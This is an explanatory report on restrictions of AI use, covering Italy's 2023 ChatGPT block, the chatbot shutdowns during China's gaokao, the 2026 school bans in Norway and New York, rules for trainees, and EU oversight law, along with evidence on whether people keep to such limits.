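Schools, professions and governments have mostly restricted AI for short periods, for particular tasks or for children. People seem to follow these limits best when somebody is watching or when they agree with the aim. It is much less clear that the limits have made anyone better at thinking. Some limits had other purposes, such as privacy or fair exams, and two of the broadest school bans began only in autumn 2026.

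### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT across the country, objecting that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models. It lifted the block in late April after OpenAI responded. The block was meant to protect personal data, not people's thinking, but it let researchers approximate a test of what happens when a whole country loses access to ChatGPT.

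People could get around Italy's ban on ChatGPT. It covered only ChatGPT, so programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology. People could also reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, found that Italians' Google searches about VPNs jumped on the first working day of the ban, then fell back over the next three. Use of Tor bridges, which hide where a connection comes from, rose by about 10% that week. Neither measure shows how many people got around the ban, since some of those who searched may have given up.

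The same paper reported the drop that Savoldi and colleagues cited, in which Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. The fall was only in releases, or finished versions of a program, and only among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation. On an average day, only about one in forty of them made a release. Broader measures of their activity showed no clear fall.

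The two researchers have since replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which no longer finds an overall drop. It compares Italian users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, with users in Austria, France and Spain. The Italians' output didn't change clearly in quantity or quality, although they were about a third less likely to close an issue, which means marking a reported fault or request as dealt with. But programmers with newer accounts were about 10% more likely to be productive on each of the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their changes.

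*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed programmers in Italy, France and Portugal through the whole ban and did find a loss, one that affected beginners most.

| Study | Programmers | Part of the ban covered | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, first version | Over 8,000 | Five working days | Releases fell by about half in one group for two days, then recovered |
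| Kreitmeir and Raschky, replacement | Over 36,000 | First four working days | No clear change overall, and beginners did more |
| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 | All four weeks | Output fell by 6.4% |

Bonabi and colleagues think four days is too short to measure a tool's contribution to software, which people design, write, test and revise over weeks. This is plausible, because the beginners' extra output was already shrinking after the second day. But over a longer period, other differences between countries, such as holidays, are more likely to affect the result. If the 6.4% is right, a programmer who worked 20 days during the ban lost the equivalent of about a day and a quarter of work.

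Neither result is a good guide to what a ban would do today. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes were slowing beginners down, and cite research in which 52% of its answers to programming questions were wrong. AI now programs far better, so people would lose more by going without it.

The ban also provides little evidence about skill. ChatGPT was four months old, so hardly anyone had relied on it long enough to forget much, and neither study tested what people could do unaided after four weeks without it. Bonabi and colleagues found that programmers took up new programming languages 8.4% less during the ban, which they count as lost skill acquisition. But the drop may only reflect fewer attempts, not less learning. Someone who writes a first program in an unfamiliar language with ChatGPT's help might be unable to write a second one alone, like some of the programmers in Anthropic's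 trial.

When ChatGPT became available again, programmers reviewed and discussed each other's code 9.6% more. This complicates the worry that AI makes people share less, which is based partly on the fall in questions on Stack Overflow. Programmers may ask a chatbot questions they would once have asked strangers, but also find it easier to comment on a colleague's work with its help.

### Switching off chatbots for China's entrance exam

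About 13.4 million students took the gaokao, China's national university entrance exam, over several days in June 2025. For many of them, it was the only thing that counted towards a university place. Tencent's Yuanbao and Moonshot's Kimi suspended photo recognition during exam hours, according to *Alibaba, Tencent freeze AI tools during high-stakes China exam* (Ding, 2025). Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao still recognised photos but refused to answer questions about a test paper.

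The companies did much the same in 2026, when 12.9 million people registered for the gaokao, according to Xinhua's *AI supports China's gaokao season, but comes with caveats* (2026). State television announced in late May that the big platforms would block photo-based answers at set times, as Asia Business Daily's *AI Also Pauses* reports. On the first morning of the exam, 伍 and 霍 (2026) tested this outside a Shenzhen exam site with a photo of a mock paper for their article *高考期间禁用AI拍题答疑？*. Doubao refused to answer, and once the exam had begun, so did Yuanbao, Qwen and DeepSeek.

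According to *大厂AI，激战高考* (王, 2026), text chat still worked. Anyone who typed out a question could perhaps have got an answer, unless the chatbot recognised it as an exam question. Coordination also seems to have been loose. Shortly before the 2026 exam, Baidu told reporters that it had received no notice of restrictions on some of its functions (Shan, 2026, *AI can assist preparation for taking 'gaokao' exams*).

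Exam-room security probably prevents far more cheating than the chatbot shutdown does. Shan reports that candidates who bring in a phone, smartwatch or smart glasses count as cheats even if the device is off, and Global Times' *Multiple regions update gaokao security rules, smart glasses banned* (2026) describes tighter searches for such glasses. The Shenzhen site also used AI to watch candidates. A candidate without a device can't consult a chatbot anyway, so the shutdown matters only if a candidate smuggles a device in or gets a photo of the paper to someone outside.

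NTU's *It's time our exams caught up with the future* (2025), a commentary from a Singapore university, doubts that China shut down AI tools during the gaokao mainly to close real loopholes. Xie Yongjiang, a law scholar quoted by Shan, defends the shutdown on the grounds that AI could hugely magnify even the smallest loophole. None of these reports measures how much cheating the shutdown prevented. It was probably worth doing anyway, because it caused little disruption. Mothership's *China shuts down AI tools during national 'gaokao' exams to prevent cheating* (2025) reports that other people, including some university students, lost a convenient function for a few hours a day.

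After China's university entrance exam, many students use AI assistants to help decide which universities and subjects to apply for. Xinhua reports that more than 10 million people used Baidu's assistant on a single day in June 2025, after the results came out. One student told 王 that on the last day he found that the assistant's figure for the lowest rank a university had admitted was off by more than a hundred places. Another student had not studied biology, but the assistant kept recommending degrees closely related to it. He also worried that students with similar scores get the same list, so many of them apply for courses with one or two places.

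Students have more reason to think for themselves about what to study than to solve physics problems unaided, because the choice depends on their own values. The shutdown protects the fairness of the exam, but no comparable measure protects students' own thinking about what to study.

### School bans in Norway and New York

Since late August 2026, Norwegian children aged 6 to 13 have not been allowed to use generative AI in school, and those aged 14 to 16 may use it only under a teacher's supervision (Stan, *Norway is banning generative AI in elementary schools starting this autumn*, 2026). *Norway enacts near AI ban for junior school pupils* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the government acted after a broad fall in test scores, which had already led it to ban smartphones in 2024.

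New York City, the largest school system in the United States, followed in September with a ban on AI for younger pupils, according to Associated Press' *NYC, U.S. largest school system, bans AI for students through 8th grade* (2026). Gould (2026), in *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*, gives the details from a presentation by city officials. The ban lasts one year and covers about 600,000 children up to about age 14, two-thirds of the city's pupils. Older pupils may make limited use of AI, for instance to learn how it works. Pupils with disabilities and those learning English keep their assistive technology. Los Angeles is also pausing pupils' use of AI, according to The News International's *AI banned for 600,000 NYC students this school year* (2026).

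Both bans keep the youngest from using AI. This fits the evidence on never-skilling, since a child who has never learned to write a paragraph can't tell what she gives up by using AI to write one. But neither ban has run for a full school year yet, and the reports announcing them include no measurements of their effects on learning.

Under a ban that applies only in school, New York pupils can still have AI do their homework, and the evidence of harm is strongest for pupils who seem to do this. The ban may also remove the kind of AI that did least harm in experiments, such as a tutor that gives only hints while a teacher watches. Schools could address the first problem by giving no marks for homework, and the second by exempting tools that have passed a test of how well pupils who used them perform without AI.

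A school can enforce a complete ban on AI much more easily than a rule about which chatbots give away too many answers, and a seven-year-old has plenty of time to learn to use AI later. A clear school rule may also influence what parents allow at home. These seem good enough reasons to try a ban for young children for a year, but they are weaker for a 13-year-old who could use a well-designed tutor.

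New York will find it hard to tell whether its ban has worked. According to Gould, the same policy keeps most children up to second grade off individual laptops and tablets, and limits older children's time on them. If scores rise, the limits on devices might be the reason. The city could compare pupils just below the cut-off with those just above it, before and during the ban, although even the older group now faces limits. It would learn more by lifting the ban next year in randomly chosen schools.

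### Universities and the honour system

Universities can't easily ban AI, because students do so much of their work alone. Estelle Qiu, a scholar quoted by Shan, works at an Australian university that lets undergraduates use it. In principle, they write their own text first, then use AI to polish it, and declare that they did. Students who follow this rule still do the thinking, but nobody can see whether a student wrote a draft before opening the chatbot.

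*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) provides some evidence on whether people comply when asked not to use AI. The researchers ran a short paid online survey in 2025 and used records of typing and pasting to look for AI-assisted answers. On Prolific, a research recruitment website, fewer than 10% of respondents seemed to have used AI when nobody mentioned it. None of the 50 respondents who were asked not to use AI seemed to have done so. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because even if 5% of people ignored such requests, there would be an 8% chance of finding none in a group of 50.

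Results were much worse on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where over 80% of respondents seemed to have used AI. When the researchers disabled copy and paste there, the quality of the data fell, so a technical barrier can make things worse when people have little interest in the task. Students gain far more from a good mark than these respondents did from $1.25, so a polite request will probably do less at a university than it did on Prolific.

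If a university returns to supervised exams, it doesn't need to trust students or catch them cheating. It can also allow AI in coursework, because the exam will reveal which students had a chatbot do everything. But a three-hour exam can't test whether someone can plan and carry out months of research. A university could partly test this by having students explain and defend their projects in person.

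### Rules for trainees

Employers have also begun to worry about deskilling. In a Boston Consulting Group survey cited by Singh and colleagues, about half of business leaders said they already saw it, and over 60% expected it to become a real threat within three to five years. These are leaders' impressions rather than measurements of skill, but they help explain why some organisations now restrict AI for people who are still learning.

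Singh and colleagues list several such rules, drawing on Keren and colleagues (2026). They add one from the oil company Shell, which requires early-career staff to frame a problem before using AI on it.

| Rule | What it might preserve | Likely weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI-free settings | Regular practice throughout a career | Patients or customers may get worse results |
| A minimum number of cases without AI before access | Skill at the start | The skill can fade later |
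| Staged access | Skill at each level of training | Someone has to judge when a trainee is ready |
| Committing to a judgment before seeing the AI's | Practice on every case | People can enter a careless first answer |
| Framing the problem first, as at Shell | The ability to work out what the question is | Managers can't easily check it |

Singh and colleagues report no results for any of these rules, so for now we have to judge them by related evidence. The doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study had each done at least 2,000 examinations, yet their unaided detection rate fell after AI was introduced. If that fall reflects lost skill, which remains uncertain, then completing a minimum number of cases early in a career does not guarantee that the skill will last. A minimum may still prevent never-skilling, which is worse than losing a skill because the trainee has nothing to relearn.

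The commit-first rule looks best for medicine. A trainee radiologist, for example, would have to record her reading of a scan before the program showed its own. She would practise on every scan, and the patient would still benefit from the program, unlike in an AI-free clinic. The hospital could enforce the rule through software and would have a record of how well she reads scans alone.

The rule takes extra time, and a trainee who knows that the program will catch her mistakes may look less carefully. She may also reject more of the program's good advice, as people did in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues.

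Shell's rule protects a different stage of work, framing the problem. The employee who does this decides what matters and what would count as an answer. If AI took over those decisions, returning them to her later would be harder than returning a calculation. But she could frame many problems without learning to solve any. She could also ask a chatbot on her own phone how to frame the problem, and her manager would probably never know.

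### What European law protects

Most of these rules try to preserve people's skills, but European law does more to preserve human control over decisions. New York's policy also includes such a rule, which prohibits teachers from using AI for grading. A teacher who marks essays herself may keep her skill at marking, but the main benefit is that a person decides the child's grade.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to design "high-risk" systems, such as programs that screen job applicants, so that the people who oversee them can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Companies must also make it possible for overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. The Act requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary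 competence, training and authority.

Awareness is weak protection, because people can know something is wrong and still fail to act well, like the airline pilots who noticed a faulty altimeter and strayed from their altitude anyway. The competence requirement is more useful, but the Act doesn't require overseers to practise without the system or prove they could do the work alone. Someone who has approved its output for ten years might therefore still count as competent.

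The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, many until as late as December 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *New York bans AI in primary school, three months after Norway did* that the Act does nothing about children who use chatbots. In education, its high-risk list covers programs that decide admissions, assess students or watch for cheating in exams.

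The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Explicit consent is one exception, but someone who has consented can still contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

If a hospital's program, with no human involved, refused the heart operation that the woman's mother needs, the mother could probably invoke this right in the EU. If a surgeon refused it after reading the program's score, she probably couldn't, unless the surgeon's part was a formality. The EU's highest court narrowed this gap in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

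None of this entitles the mother to a surgeon who works without AI, because neither law includes a general right to a human or non-digital alternative. The Swiss canton of Geneva went further in principle in 2023, when voters added a right to digital integrity to its constitution, including a right to an offline life. Such a right would matter most to people who abstain from AI entirely or can't use it.

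A rule that a human must make the final decision is worth little if that person has lost the skill to judge. A surgeon who can no longer estimate a risk unaided can follow the rule, but he will mostly approve what the program recommends. Lawmakers could support both human control and skill by requiring overseers to pass an unaided test every few years.

### Do short and narrow limits hold better?

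People seem likely to obey a short, supervised limit on one task and evade a long, general one. The comparison below also includes some experiments from earlier sections, because researchers recorded rule-breaking more carefully than governments have.

| Limit | Length | Supervised? | Did people keep to it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turkish maths classes: no other websites | 90 minutes | Yes | Staff attended every session to make sure |
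| Middlebury students' first test: no AI | Under an hour | In a laboratory | No, many broke the rules |
| Online survey on Prolific: a request not to use AI | 5 minutes | No | Apparently all 50 did |
| METR's programming tasks without AI | Hours per task | No | Partly, as 30% to 50% held some tasks back |
| South Korean heavy users: no chatbots | Four working days | No | 10 of 11 did |
| Italy's ban on ChatGPT | Four weeks | No | Some evaded it, but nobody knows how many |

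The Turkish classes and the Italian ban fit the expected pattern. But the Middlebury students broke a short limit in a laboratory, and METR's programmers avoided a limit that applied to single tasks. The South Koreans kept to a broad limit although nobody was monitoring them.

Motivation probably explains these exceptions better than the length of the limits does. The South Koreans had volunteered to give up chatbots and could put off difficult work until the four days were over. METR's programmers had real work to finish and could do it faster with AI. If this is right, whether a limit holds depends more on whether people want it than on how long it lasts. A government that imposed a permanent cap on AI's accuracy would face the Italian problem for years, with many people who had never agreed to the cap.

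The effect of a limit depends on how long it lasts. Lambiotte's model implies that people who have lost a skill need to go without AI for longer than the skill takes to recover, and no exam or five-minute survey lasts that long. The limits that are easiest to supervise are therefore usually too short to rebuild a lost skill.

An exam can still influence how students work for months beforehand, because they know it is coming and have a reason to practise alone. A Tianjin teacher told Xinhua that AI helps disciplined students who try each problem first, while those who copy its answers finish sooner and build up gaps in their knowledge. Schools and employers could use the same incentive by allowing AI for most of the year but announcing in advance that it will end with an unaided test. This will probably work better if practice earns no marks, because the Turkish pupils, whose practice counted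 towards their grades, often asked for answers even when an exam was minutes away.
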